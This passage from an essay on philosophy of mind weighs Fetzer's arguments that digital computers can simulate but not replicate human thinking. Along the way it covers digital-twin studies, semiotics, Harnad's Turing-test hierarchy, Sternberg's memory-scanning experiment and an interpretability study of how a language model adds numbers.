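But "some possible person" is too easy a target. A possible person might answer every question with "six", and a machine that did the same would match that person exactly. The machine has to behave as people ordinarily do, across a wide range of situations and for long enough that consistency matters. If it says on Monday that it grew up by the sea, it should still know about tides on Friday. This is harder than passing as a person in a short conversation, but it doesn't require knowing any actual person's secret motives, so Fetzer's epistemic obstacle no longer applies.

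The reply less clearly defeats Landgrebe and Smith, who could say that a new person is as hard to model as an existing one. People cope with a world full of complex systems, and perhaps a machine could do that only with models that nobody can build. Simon answers that people don't cope so well. Hardly anyone can cope with a stock market crash, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If flawed approximations are enough for us, they may be enough for a machine. Simon admits that this doesn't show that such a machine is possible.

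Some researchers who try to imitate individuals settle for the easier target of behaviour that a similar person could have shown. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) accepts this standard for "digital twins", which in this field are models that use one person's answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. It calls every such twin "a lossy representation" because no set of data captures a whole person.

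### Experiments on real individuals

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. Participants and their simulations then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

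The simulations matched the participants' answers on 68.85 per cent of the questions, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25 per cent of their earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result of 0.85, meaning that the simulations matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants did themselves. Simulations based only on age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on this scale, so the interviews raised the score by just 0.14.

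A score of 1 also doesn't mean a perfect likeness. Anna makes the same choice on 58 per cent of pairs of mornings, and the machine that always makes tea matches her choice on 70 per cent of mornings, so it scores 1.21.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. It matched 60.4 per cent of survey answers given only demographic details, 69.4 per cent with the interview, and 72.8 per cent with the interview and the person's other survey answers. The participants' own consistency was 79.5 per cent on the questions used this time. The model got some answers right by finding them in the transcript, and some by ordinary inference, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected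 the data before that.

Richer information did not improve the simulations' predictions in five games in which participants chose how to divide or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A smaller model that the researchers trained on participants' responses reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

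The most demanding follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), is less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Across the 164 outcomes measured, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match. Random answers scored 0.629, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model given only demographic details scored 0.746, so the hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

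The twins did slightly better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. The average correlation was 0.20, against 0.15 for demographic details alone. This test is stricter than checking whether a twin gives high and low answers to the same questions as its human. If almost everyone trusts doctors more than advertisers, the twins can all reproduce that pattern without distinguishing one person from another.

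These results are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues, who found in their revision that simulations with interview and survey data agreed with the actual person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent. The results may differ because Park and colleagues' richest simulations had seen a person's answers to the rest of the same survey, while Peng and colleagues tested their twins on unfamiliar subjects. A newer model may also have helped. In any case, Fetzer's argument concerned what people do in the course of their lives, and questionnaires test only a small and rather scripted part of that.

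Two experiments from 2026 come closer to everyday behaviour. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to produce imitations of the volunteer's replies. Judges ranked the real and imitation replies by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had read a short profile of the volunteer, ranked some imitations above the real replies. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often. This shows that imitations can pass for somebody who fits a person's profile without passing for that person. The experiment used only one volunteer and a small language model, so it can't show how well the best current systems would do.

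Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, filmed an office for a working week and compared five of its regular occupants with simulated versions of them. The cameras recorded when people used a computer, talked, ate, took a break, used a phone or left the room. The simulations came closest to the real mix of activities when the researchers supplied statistics on what people tended to do next and at what time of day. But those simulated workers switched activities too often, and each one's days were too similar. Cheng and colleagues found that figures for the whole group could look right even when those for individuals were wrong.

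## Do digital computers think by the same processes as people?

Fetzer's main case against computer minds is that digital computers do not replicate human thinking, however well they simulate it. He argued that they differ from minds in what their symbols mean (the static difference), how one thought leads to the next (the dynamic difference), and how emotion and personal history influence thinking (the affective difference). Rapaport took the premises of the three arguments for these differences from Fetzer's 2001 book and later talks, and disputed at least one premise in each.

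### Signs and their users

Fetzer held that minds are semiotic systems, meaning systems for which one thing can stand for another. He took the idea from the American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914). Smoke is a sign of fire only to someone, such as a walker who sees it above a wood and takes it to mean fire. The relation therefore involves the smoke, the fire and the walker, and Peirce held that it cannot be broken down into relations between pairs. Giving is similar, since it takes a giver, a gift and a receiver.

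In his chapter for Floridi's guide, Fetzer draws this as a triangle. The smoke has a causal relation with the walker, because light from it reaches her eyes. It has a grounding relation with the fire, here because the fire produced it. In the interpretant relation, which joins all three, the walker takes the smoke to stand for the fire. For Fetzer, the meaning of a sign is everything its user might do in its presence, given her motives, beliefs, abilities and so on. For the walker, that might include turning back or phoning for help.

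Signs differ in how they relate to what they stand for. An icon resembles it, as a passport photograph resembles the passport's owner. An index is a cause or effect of it, as smoke is an effect of fire. A symbol is associated with it only by habit, as the word "fire" is for English speakers. The same thing can be any of these, depending on who sees it and when. In Fetzer's example, a driver might take a red traffic light as an icon, because it looks like other red lights, as an index of a fault, if it has been red for ten minutes, or as a symbol that means "stop".

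According to Fetzer, digital computers lack the grounding relation. A computer that processes a tax return may give the same figures as an accountant. For the accountant, the figures stand for income, deductions and tax due, but the computer processes them only as marks that differ in features such as shape and position. Fetzer's static argument follows, with Rapaport's response to each premise.

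1. Computers manipulate marks on the basis of the marks' shapes, sizes and relative positions. *Rapaport agrees, but adds that computers also respond to other relations among marks.*
2. These features affect what a computer does, but the marks do not stand for anything for the computer. *Rapaport denies that this is true of all computers.*
3. Minds use signs that stand for other things for them. *Rapaport raises no objection.*

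Fetzer concluded that computers are not semiotic systems and therefore do not have minds. His argument depends almost entirely on the claim that marks stand for nothing for a computer. Rapaport points out that Fetzer worded this as a claim about what computers do, but he needed one about what they could do, since one tax program is not evidence about every program that could be written.

Fetzer also proposed a test for whether a mark stands for something for the machine itself, which Konderak (2015) examines in detail in *On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis*. The mark must be able to affect the system's behaviour, and the fact that it stands for something must make a difference to that behaviour. A pocket calculator passes only the first part of the test. Pressing "2" changes the display, but the calculator would work the same way if people used its numerals as a code for musical notes.

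### Meaning from relations among symbols

Rapaport's main reply is that a symbol can get its meaning from its relations to other symbols in the same system. Suppose a robot's camera is facing an ice cube. The camera's signals cause the robot to create an internal symbol for the object, and the robot already has one for the phrase "ice cube". Once the robot links the two symbols, it has an internal counterpart of the relation between the phrase and the object, which a program can work with. Rapaport thinks people are in the same position. Light from the ice cube makes some of a person's neurons fire, and other firings correspond to the phrase. She can never compare either with the ice cube as it is apart from her senses.

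In *How minds can be computational systems*, Rapaport (1998) describes Cassie, a program that his group at Buffalo built to read English sentences and store their content as a network of linked items. He says an item's meaning for Cassie is its place in the network. Konderak uses programs of the same family to answer Fetzer's test. Suppose such a program has an item for Russia and then reads about "the country that the novel *War and Peace* is about". If the network already records that the novel is about Russia, the program attaches the new phrase to its existing item; otherwise it creates a new one. The same words change the program in different ways, depending on whether it treats them as standing for a country it has already stored, and nothing like this happens in the calculator.

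But links among symbols can't be the whole of meaning. If someone removed every label from the network, only a pattern of points and lines would remain. That pattern might fit companies and their products as well as it fits countries and novels, and nothing inside the network would determine which it was about. Rapaport can answer this because he also expects some of the symbols to come from perception. The ice cube caused the robot's symbol for it, and by Fetzer's own definition an effect can be an index of its cause. A computer with a camera can therefore have the grounding relation that Fetzer thought computers lacked.

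Fetzer could still say that the symbol is an index only for the engineers who understand the robot. The robot's behaviour would then be important evidence. If it fetches the ice cube when asked, looks for it when somebody has moved it, and stops looking when it finds a puddle, its symbol for the ice cube serves many of the functions that a sign serves for a person.

Konderak adds that "grounding" has two senses. In discussions of AI, it usually means connecting a symbol to its meaning without relying on a human interpreter, which Fetzer thought computers could not do. For Peirce, a sign's "ground" was the respect in which it stands for its object. Konderak illustrates this second sense with Woody Allen's joke about a man who takes a speed-reading course, reads *War and Peace* in twenty minutes and reports that it involves Russia. The man has picked out one respect, though not a very informative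 one. Konderak argues that a program like Cassie also selects a respect when it uses only the part of its network relevant to its current task.

### Private marks and red lights

Rapaport offers three more arguments that computers can be semiotic systems. The first comes from Lorenzo Incardona, who defines a semiotic system as anything that carries out a process leading from a mark to an "interpretant", Peirce's term for the further sign that a mark produces in its user. Algorithms lead from inputs to outputs, and computers run algorithms, so he concludes that computers are semiotic systems.

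This is too easy, because it would make the tax program a semiotic system as well. It also assumes that an output interprets the input, which is often false. For example, the figure for tax due is not what the figure for income means. Rapaport makes much the same point against Fetzer earlier in his article, saying that an input does not necessarily stand for the output.

Albert Goldfain's argument is better. Suppose a computer counts some objects and makes up a new mark for each number: b4532 for the first, b182 for the second and b9000 for the third. To add one to b182, it moves to the next mark and gets b9000. It can therefore do arithmetic without ordinary numerals. A person who sees only the marks can't tell which numbers they stand for, so their meaning doesn't come from that person. Yet anyone who learns the order can pair b182 with "2" and b9000 with "3", and check that the computer's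 sums are right.

Fetzer claimed that a computer's marks mean something only to its users, but in this example they mean nothing to the users until somebody finds out how the computer uses them. However, the example is a favourable one because it involves numbers. Being three may just be coming after two and before four, so a mark's place in a counting sequence can determine which number it stands for, but it can't determine that a mark stands for income.

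The third argument is about driving. Fetzer says that a red light means "stop" to people who know the rules of the road, but not to a computer. Rapaport replies that it can if the computer has those rules in its memory and uses them to drive. Having the rules in memory is not enough. IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could store the rule about red lights and reason about it, but nobody would say that red lights meant anything to it. Rapaport's own examples are vehicles from competitions run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but the driverless taxis that now stop at red lights in ordinary city traffic are better examples.

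Two imaginary cars show what more is needed. One has a sensor that applies the brakes whenever it detects a bright red light. The other distinguishes traffic lights from other lights, works out which of them applies to its lane, and drives past a red shop sign. A red light affects both cars, but only the second responds to it as a traffic light. By Fetzer's own test, the light therefore comes close to standing for something for that car. He might object that the car doesn't care whether it arrives safely, so stopping matters only to the passengers. That objection is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether marks stand for something for the car to whether the car has motives.

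### Can a computer make a mistake?

Fetzer's general criterion for having a mind was the capacity to make a mistake, by which he meant wrongly taking one thing to stand for another. His example is a dog that barks at a bush moving in the wind because it mistakes the bush for a stranger. He did not count a computer's malfunction from a broken part as a mistake. In his chapter for Floridi's guide, he compared abstract Turing machines, actual computers and people.

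| | Turing machines | Digital computers | Human beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite capacities | Yes | No | No |
| Can malfunction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can make mistakes | No | No | Yes |

The criterion is sensible, because a thing can be wrong only if it takes something to stand for something else. A stone rolling down a hill can't be wrong about anything. But Fetzer's "No" for digital computers is doubtful. A driverless car might brake because it has misclassified a red balloon as a traffic light, even though none of its parts has failed and its program is running normally.

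Fetzer could say that the engineers made the mistake, which is plausible if they wrote a rule such as "stop for anything round and red". It is less plausible if the car learned to recognise traffic lights from thousands of pictures, because then nobody wrote the faulty rule. The car is wrong only by the standard its engineers set when they trained it to stop for traffic lights, but the dog didn't choose its standard either if its alertness to strangers comes from evolution and breeding.

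Marks therefore stand for nothing for calculators and tax programs, but Fetzer didn't show that this is true of every computer. He seems to have left room for exceptions. In a passage that Setzer quotes, he allowed that people and digital machines may be "different sorts of semiotic systems", and in his 2004 chapter he counts any "inanimate machine capable of using signs" as a thinking thing. So on his own theory, whether a machine thinks depends on whether it uses signs, and we can't tell that just from knowing that it is a digital computer.

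### Algorithms and ordinary thinking

The dynamic argument is about how thinking proceeds, whatever the thoughts mean.

1. Programs govern computers, and a program is a causal model of an algorithm. *Rapaport raises no objection.*
2. An algorithm is a procedure for reaching a definite solution to a problem in a finite number of steps. *Rapaport accepts the definition, but says that it leaves out much of what computers do.*
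3. Most human thinking, including dreams, daydreams and ordinary thought, is not a procedure of this kind. *Rapaport partly agrees, but says that an algorithm might still produce it.*

Fetzer concluded that programs do not govern most human thinking, so minds are not computers.

His definition of an algorithm is standard but too narrow for this argument. A cash machine is meant to keep serving customers until somebody switches it off, so it never arrives at a final answer. A chess program often chooses a good move that isn't the best one. Rapaport uses the broader word "procedure" to cover such cases. People don't always solve problems reliably and then stop, but neither do ordinary computers, so this is not a difference between them.

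Fetzer also contrasted algorithms with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Rapaport calls this a false contrast, because a heuristic for one problem is an algorithm for another problem whose solution is good enough for the first. For example, a postwoman on a straight road has three letters left to deliver, to houses 1 mile east, 2 miles west and 5 miles east of her. Her heuristic is to always go to the nearest remaining house. She travels 1 mile east, 3 miles back to the western house and 7 miles to the last one, a total of 11 miles. Going west first would have taken only 2 + 7 = 9 miles, because she would have passed the nearer eastern house on her way to the farther one.

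Her rule does not reliably find the shortest route, but it does reliably give the nearest remaining house at each step, and a computer could easily follow it. The same reply applies to perception, which, according to Setzer, Fetzer called non-computational because it is fallible. A face-recognition program may often misidentify people even though it carries out every step of its algorithm correctly.

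Dreams are different, because they don't seem to be attempts to solve a problem. Rapaport replies that Fetzer asked whether a dream is an algorithm, when he should have asked whether an algorithm could produce one. Rapaport later compared this with drawing. A computer can store a picture as an array of ones and zeros, but it can also move a pen across paper. The line of ink is not an array of ones and zeros, yet a computation produced it.

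On one theory, dreams happen when neurons fire at random during sleep and the brain interprets the firings as if they had causes in the outside world. If a computer could carry out the interpretations a waking brain makes, it could presumably interpret random firings too. Rapaport admits that nobody really knows what dreams are. This makes it hard to be confident either that dreams are non-computational or that a computer could have them.

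Fetzer's other main example was association. A familiar scent may remind someone of different things on different occasions, even when the circumstances appear to be the same. Rapaport suggests that the circumstances may only appear the same, and mentions theories of spreading activation, in which each idea passes some activity to the ideas linked to it. Suppose the smell of chlorine sends 4 units of activity to "swimming lessons" and 3 to "cleaning the bath", and the more active idea comes to mind. The person normally thinks of swimming lessons. But if she has recently noticed that her bath is dirty, "cleaning the bath" might already have 2 units, and the smell brings it to 5. She then thinks of cleaning, although the rule hasn't changed.

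Fetzer also argued that algorithms always give the same output for the same input, whereas thinking may involve chance. Algorithms in the strict sense do behave this way, but a program can also use a source of random numbers, as chatbots commonly do when selecting the next word. A random element in thinking would therefore not distinguish people from digital computers.

Most thinking is not a reliable procedure for solving a problem, but this doesn't establish the difference Fetzer wanted between thinking and computing. In *Thinking and computing*, he concluded that because the two are not the same, anyone who wants to understand thought must study thinking and not computing. Rapaport agrees that a computer can compute without thinking. An operating system, for instance, manages files and programs but probably doesn't think. But Rapaport and Fetzer disagree about whether computing can produce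 thought.

However, Rapaport's defence does not show that computers would think in the way people do. His version of computationalism allows that a process can be computable without being a computation. For example, a computer can use Kepler's laws to work out the planets' positions, but the planets arguably don't compute them. Rapaport allows that the human mind might be like this, although he doubts it. He also compares computing with driving to a place that people can also reach on foot. If brains produce thoughts without computing, a computer might reach the same thoughts as a person by a different process. In Fetzer's terms, it would simulate the person without replicating her, even if Rapaport is right that it would really be thinking.

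Nobody has shown that brains and computers use different processes. Even Setzer, who mostly sides with Fetzer, asks whether anyone could prove by algorithmic means that a process is not algorithmic.

### Emotion and personal history

The affective argument begins in the same way as the dynamic one.

1. Programs govern computers, and a program is a causal model of an algorithm. *Rapaport again raises no objection.*
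2. Emotions, attitudes and personal histories do not affect algorithms. *Rapaport replies that programs can take all three into account.*
3. What moves a person from one thought to the next includes things that do not affect computers. *Rapaport denies this, for the same reason.*

Fetzer concluded that thinking and computing are controlled by different kinds of process, an argument closely connected to his theory of signs. In his 2011 article, he held that a sign's effect on behaviour depends on the same personal influences that make someone like Anna hard to simulate. He also defined a word's meaning for a particular person partly by the examples she has come across and partly by her attitudes and emotions towards them. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood and someone who grew up with a gentle one may agree on which animals are dogs, but by his definition "dog" means something different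 to each.

What a computer does depends on its stored information as well as its algorithm, and experience can change that information even though it doesn't normally rewrite the algorithm's steps. Two robots could run the same program, which stores a number between 0 and 1 for how wary the robot is of dogs. The number starts at 0, moves halfway towards 1 after a bite, and moves halfway towards 0 after a friendly meeting. The first robot is bitten and then has a friendly meeting, so its number goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The second has a friendly meeting and is then bitten, so its number stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. If the program makes a robot cross the road to avoid a dog whenever the number is above 0.4, only the second robot crosses. The robots behave differently because they had the same two experiences in a different order.

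Researchers have built far more detailed models. Rapaport cites computational theories of emotion, from Herbert Simon's in 1967 to Paul Thagard's in 2006, and his own program that works out the meanings of unfamiliar words. Such work refutes the claim that attitudes and histories can't affect what a program does.

If Fetzer meant felt emotion, the robots lack it, because a number for wariness is not a feeling of fear. But his argument was about mentality, so he would also need to show that a thing can't think unless it feels. A more modest objection is that human fear also changes what people notice and remember, and how their bodies work, so a program with a single number for fear replicates very little of it. This is a fair objection to a simple model, but a better model might meet it.

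### Fetzer and neural networks

Fetzer was friendlier to connectionism, which explains thinking by the activity of networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The network learns by changing these weights. A pattern of activity across many units can represent something, such as a cat, even if no single unit does.

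In Floridi's guide, Fetzer praised connectionist networks for recognising familiar patterns with parts missing, coping with new examples, and losing abilities gradually when damaged. He also liked that they handle several streams of information at once, as an animal does when it smells and hears a predator before seeing it. He thought his theory of signs fitted connectionism "like a hand in a glove", because patterns of neural activity could serve as internal signs.

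But he was praising connectionism as an account of brains, whereas most artificial networks are programs running on digital computers. Setzer objects that these networks are algorithmic too, and that their structure stays fixed while the connections in a brain keep changing. Setzer is right that they are algorithmic, since a program specifies every multiplication and addition. This is a problem for Fetzer. If running a program prevents a system from thinking, an artificial network fails for the same reason as the tax program. If the patterns matter more than the arithmetic that produces them, an artificial network may be able to think, but so may a digital computer.

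The affective difference is especially hard to apply to networks, because most of what a network can do comes from its training history. Fetzer's point about fixed structure has some force, though, because a language model's weights usually stay the same once training ends. A conversation then affects a later one only if someone saves it or uses it for more training. The dynamic difference is also hard to apply. A language model calculates each word in a finite number of steps, but with no guarantee that the word will be good, so it resembles the postwoman more than it resembles Fetzer's ideal algorithm. The static difference is much harder to dismiss.

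### Do a language model's words mean anything to it?

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reflect the surrounding tokens, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers train a model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

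In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds. They reject the response that a model might borrow its meanings from other speakers, the way a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because she defers to people who can.

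Others think a model's words can have meaning without the model intending anything. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer to people and places because a chain of communication connects those names to the writers of the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that this chain exists, but argues that the outputs can still be true or false because of the intentions behind the model's design.

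If either of these views is right, a chatbot's statement that Paris is in France can be true. But this wouldn't refute Fetzer, who never denied that a computer's marks could mean something to people, and marks of that kind can be correct, like the figures in a tax return. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is closer to his concern, since a model that intended to say something with its words would presumably be using them as signs itself. But anyone who thinks models use words this way will also dispute the premise that they can't have the right intentions.

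Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, also concludes that language models work syntactically and not semantically. This falls short of conceding Fetzer's point, because by "syntax" Rapaport means all the relations among a system's own symbols, and by "semantics" its relations to the outside world. He has long argued that relations among symbols can give rise to understanding. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they see them as stringing words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Rapaport notes that one could describe a brain just as unflatteringly, as a system for firing neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that those firings yield meaning. Still, he says it is not at all clear that language models understand language.

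Fetzer's earlier account of meaning suggests a reason for doubt. It relied on perception to produce some of a system's symbols, and a model trained only on text has no perception. It is connected to cats through people who saw them and wrote about them. Fetzer would have found this important, because he thought children form concepts by doing things, before they learn the words. They suck nipples, play with balls and draw with crayons long before they can name any of these things. Such a model has learned the names without doing anything with the objects. This is a much better objection than that the model only handles marks.

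The objection is weaker for models that take in pictures or control robots, since they have a more direct connection to things in the world. Such a connection might give a model's words meaning even if it came after the model had learned them. Konderak imagines a scientist who creates an exact physical copy of a person. At first the copy's words don't refer to anything, because the copy has never encountered anything, but they come to refer as it deals with the world. There is reason to doubt that the copy's words would mean nothing at first, though. A copy of a coffee drinker would ask for coffee and drink it on its first morning, and it seems odd to say that its word "coffee" didn't yet mean anything.

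Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained language model represents things and uses those representations, as well as predicting the next word. Some people say that a model can't understand because it only predicts the next word, which Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". People who argue this way overlook the model's later training and treat the task that shaped the system as a complete description of what it does.

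Given "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should continue with "are", because "keys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, it became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This is close to what Fetzer's test requires, since something inside the model carries information about grammatical number, and that information affects what the model does. But the information is about words, so the experiment doesn't show that anything inside the model stands for actual keys.

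Fetzer's criterion of making mistakes is also hard to apply. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If its task is to predict what people write, "Sydney" might be a good prediction because many people believe it, though, as Rapaport stresses, being likely is different from being true. If its developers trained it to answer questions correctly, the answer is wrong by the standard they set, as the car was wrong about the balloon. For the answer to count as a mistake in Fetzer's sense, however, something inside the model would also have to stand for the city, and the wrong answer alone does not show that anything does.

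## How could anyone tell whether two systems share a process?

Suppose someone seals the table chip and the first Euclid chip, which both find greatest common divisors, in identical boxes. Both give the right answer for every pair of numbers from 1 to 100, so no one could tell from the answers which box holds which chip. Matching answers therefore can't prove replication, though a lasting difference between them would have ruled it out.

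Timing the boxes would help to tell them apart. The Euclid chip needs one division for 90 and 45, three for 48 and 18, and nine for 89 and 55, so it should take longest over the last pair. The table chip should take about the same time over all three. Faults would also help. A damaged table entry for 48 and 18 spoils only that answer. If the Euclid chip makes an error when it divides 18 by 12, it gets both 48 and 18 and 30 and 18 wrong, because both calculations include that step. Someone could also open the boxes and trace the circuits. Cognitive scientists use versions of all three methods, though each can mislead. An engineer could, for instance, add delays to the table chip until its timing matched the Euclid chip's.

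### Harnad's hierarchy of tests

In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) ranked tests for minds by how much of a person a candidate has to match. The lowest level is written with a small "t", for "toy", because it covers only a fragment of what people do.

| Level | What the candidate has to match | Nearest of Fetzer's standards |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | One ability, such as playing chess | Simulation over a narrow range |
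| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages | Simulation of verbal behaviour |
| T3 | Everything a person can do with words, objects and other people | Simulation of all outward behaviour |
| T4 | The above, and the internal workings of the brain and body | Replication in fine detail |
| T5 | A person in every physical respect, down to the molecules | Emulation |

T2 drops the party game from Turing's test and requires the candidate to correspond with any number of people, for a lifetime if necessary. Harnad thought fooling 70 per cent of people once was scientifically meaningless. By his standard, the language models that passed for people in games of five or fifteen minutes have not passed T2. T3 adds a robot body. Harnad preferred T3 partly because a pen pal might enclose an object with a letter and ask for comments on it, and partly because he accepted Searle's argument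 that a program alone could pass T2 without having a mind.

Harnad's tests match Fetzer's standards only loosely, especially between T3 and T4. A silicon machine that followed a person's reasoning step by step might replicate her thinking in Fetzer's sense. It would still fail T4, which requires parts so similar in function to ours that surgeons could swap them with a person's at any scale. The hierarchy therefore has no separate test for replication at the level of algorithms. T5 is also stricter than emulation, which requires only the same kind of material and similar processes. Harnad's candidates need only be indistinguishable from people in general, so the difficulty of simulating one particular person doesn't arise.

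Harnad argued that T3 is the decisive level. He imagined nine man-made candidates, of which three pass T3 but not T4, three pass T4 but not T5, and three pass T5. The first three don't bleed, and the next three bleed the wrong kind of blood. You have been friends with all nine for forty years when you learn that people built them. Harnad expected everyone to agree that none of them should lose their civil rights.

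This is persuasive as advice on how to treat the nine, since wrongly deciding that a friend has no mind would be a terrible mistake. It is much weaker as evidence about how they work. The three that pass only T3 could use three quite different processes, and forty years of friendship might never reveal the difference. Harnad accepted that neuroscience might supply clues for building a robot that passes T3, and that some internal features might prove necessary for passing. But he thought T3 would remain the final test, because people have never needed brain scans to recognise one another's minds.

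### Fetzer and Harnad in 1993

Fetzer had already disputed this in 1993, when Harnad was calling the robotic test the Total Turing Test. Fetzer held that passing it gives only partial and fallible evidence of a mind like ours. An observer may interpret a robot's symbols as standing for cups and chairs even if they mean nothing to the robot, and on his account of signs such a robot would have no mind. Robots that behave alike may also differ in their origins or insides. He therefore wanted CT scans, X-rays and surgery to count as evidence, and thought the final step had to be an inference to the best explanation.

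If two systems matched in their answers, timing, errors and internal activity, a shared process might be the best explanation, even though no single match would prove it. People often reason this way. A teacher who finds the same three odd spelling mistakes in two pupils' essays concludes that one copied from the other, though she saw neither of them write, because copying explains the mistakes better than coincidence does.

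In *Harnad responds*, Harnad denied that his test was behaviourist and described it as reverse engineering, which means working out how something was made by trying to build it. Fetzer had asked for a theory of the mind, and Harnad replied that the theory would be "the full description of the internal structures and processes" that enabled the robot to pass the test. He considered further internal tests useful only if they helped engineers build a robot that could pass sooner.

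But a full description of the robot explains how the robot does what people do, which may not be how people do it. If two robots passed using different processes, there would be two such descriptions, and at least one would be wrong about people. Harnad compared this to physics, where several final theories might fit all the data equally well. The comparison is not close, because his rival theories differ only over things that nobody could ever observe, while anyone who opened the two robots could see that they work differently. Harnad may be right that such differences don't matter for having a mind, but they are what determines whether two systems share a process, and on that question Fetzer had the stronger argument.

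### Strong equivalence

Scans help only if we know what kind of similarity to look for. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a standard in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, made up of the same basic operations. Pylyshyn called a system's basic operations its functional architecture.

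Like McLaughlin's basic cognitive algorithms, these basic operations set a level of description below which differences don't count. The difficulty is then finding out which operations are basic for a person.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) renames Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" because it requires a shared architecture, which brains and language models don't have. The paper reserves "strong equivalence" for a looser match between descriptions of the two processes, which is closer to what Fetzer meant by replication. Pylyshyn himself saw that a standard could be too strict, remarking in 1979 that applying every possible restriction to a model would mean reproducing a whole human being (cited in Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026).

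### Sternberg's stopwatch

Pylyshyn treated timing as important evidence of strong equivalence. If a person and a program follow the same steps, problems that need more steps should take both of them longer, even if their actual times differ.

The classic example is a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Participants memorised a list of one to six digits, such as 4, 9, 1. Sternberg then showed them a test digit. They pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't, as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The average response time rose in nearly a straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit on the list, from about 435 milliseconds with one digit to 625 with six.

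Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 397 milliseconds of the response time would cover everything that doesn't depend on the list, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

He also inferred that people don't stop when they find a match. Someone who stopped would need an average of three and a half comparisons to find a digit in a list of six, but all six to establish that a digit was missing. Each extra digit would add only half as much time to "yes" answers as to "no" answers. In fact it added about the same to both. Carrying on after a match could be quicker overall if checking for a match after each comparison takes longer than making the comparisons.

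The straight line also counts against one kind of parallel process, in which all the comparisons start together and none slows the others down. The person has to wait for the slowest comparison, and a longer list is more likely to include a slow one, so the time increases, but by less with each added item. The table gives the average time for the comparisons alone. The middle column assumes that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average and varies randomly, following an exponential distribution.

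| Digits on the list | One at a time | All at once, independently | All at once, sharing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 57 | 76 |
| 3 | 114 | 70 | 114 |
| 4 | 152 | 79 | 152 |
| 5 | 190 | 87 | 190 |
| 6 | 228 | 93 | 228 |

Sternberg's line fits a parallel process as well as a serial one. Suppose all the comparisons run at once but share a fixed amount of some mental resource, and a single comparison at full speed takes 38 milliseconds. With three digits, each comparison runs at a third of full speed and takes 3 × 38 = 114 milliseconds, the same as three comparisons in a row. From the early 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend showed that parallel models of this general kind can reproduce the predictions of serial ones exactly, including the random variation in the times.

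More elaborate experiments can help show whether a system makes two comparisons one after the other or side by side. Suppose an experimenter can slow either comparison by 20 milliseconds. Slowing both adds 40 milliseconds to the total time if they happen one after the other, but only 20 if they happen side by side and would otherwise finish together. This works only if slowing one comparison doesn't affect the other, which may not be true when they share resources. Timing narrows the range of possible processes, but it always requires an added assumption about how the parts affect one another.

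### A language model does a sum

Researchers can examine the inside of a language model far more thoroughly than the inside of a brain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, and traced which features affected which. They then tested their account by changing features and checking whether the outputs changed as expected.

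The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer at roughly 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The last-digit feature works like an entry in a look-up table, and it reminded ht0324, in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, of memorising multiplication tables.

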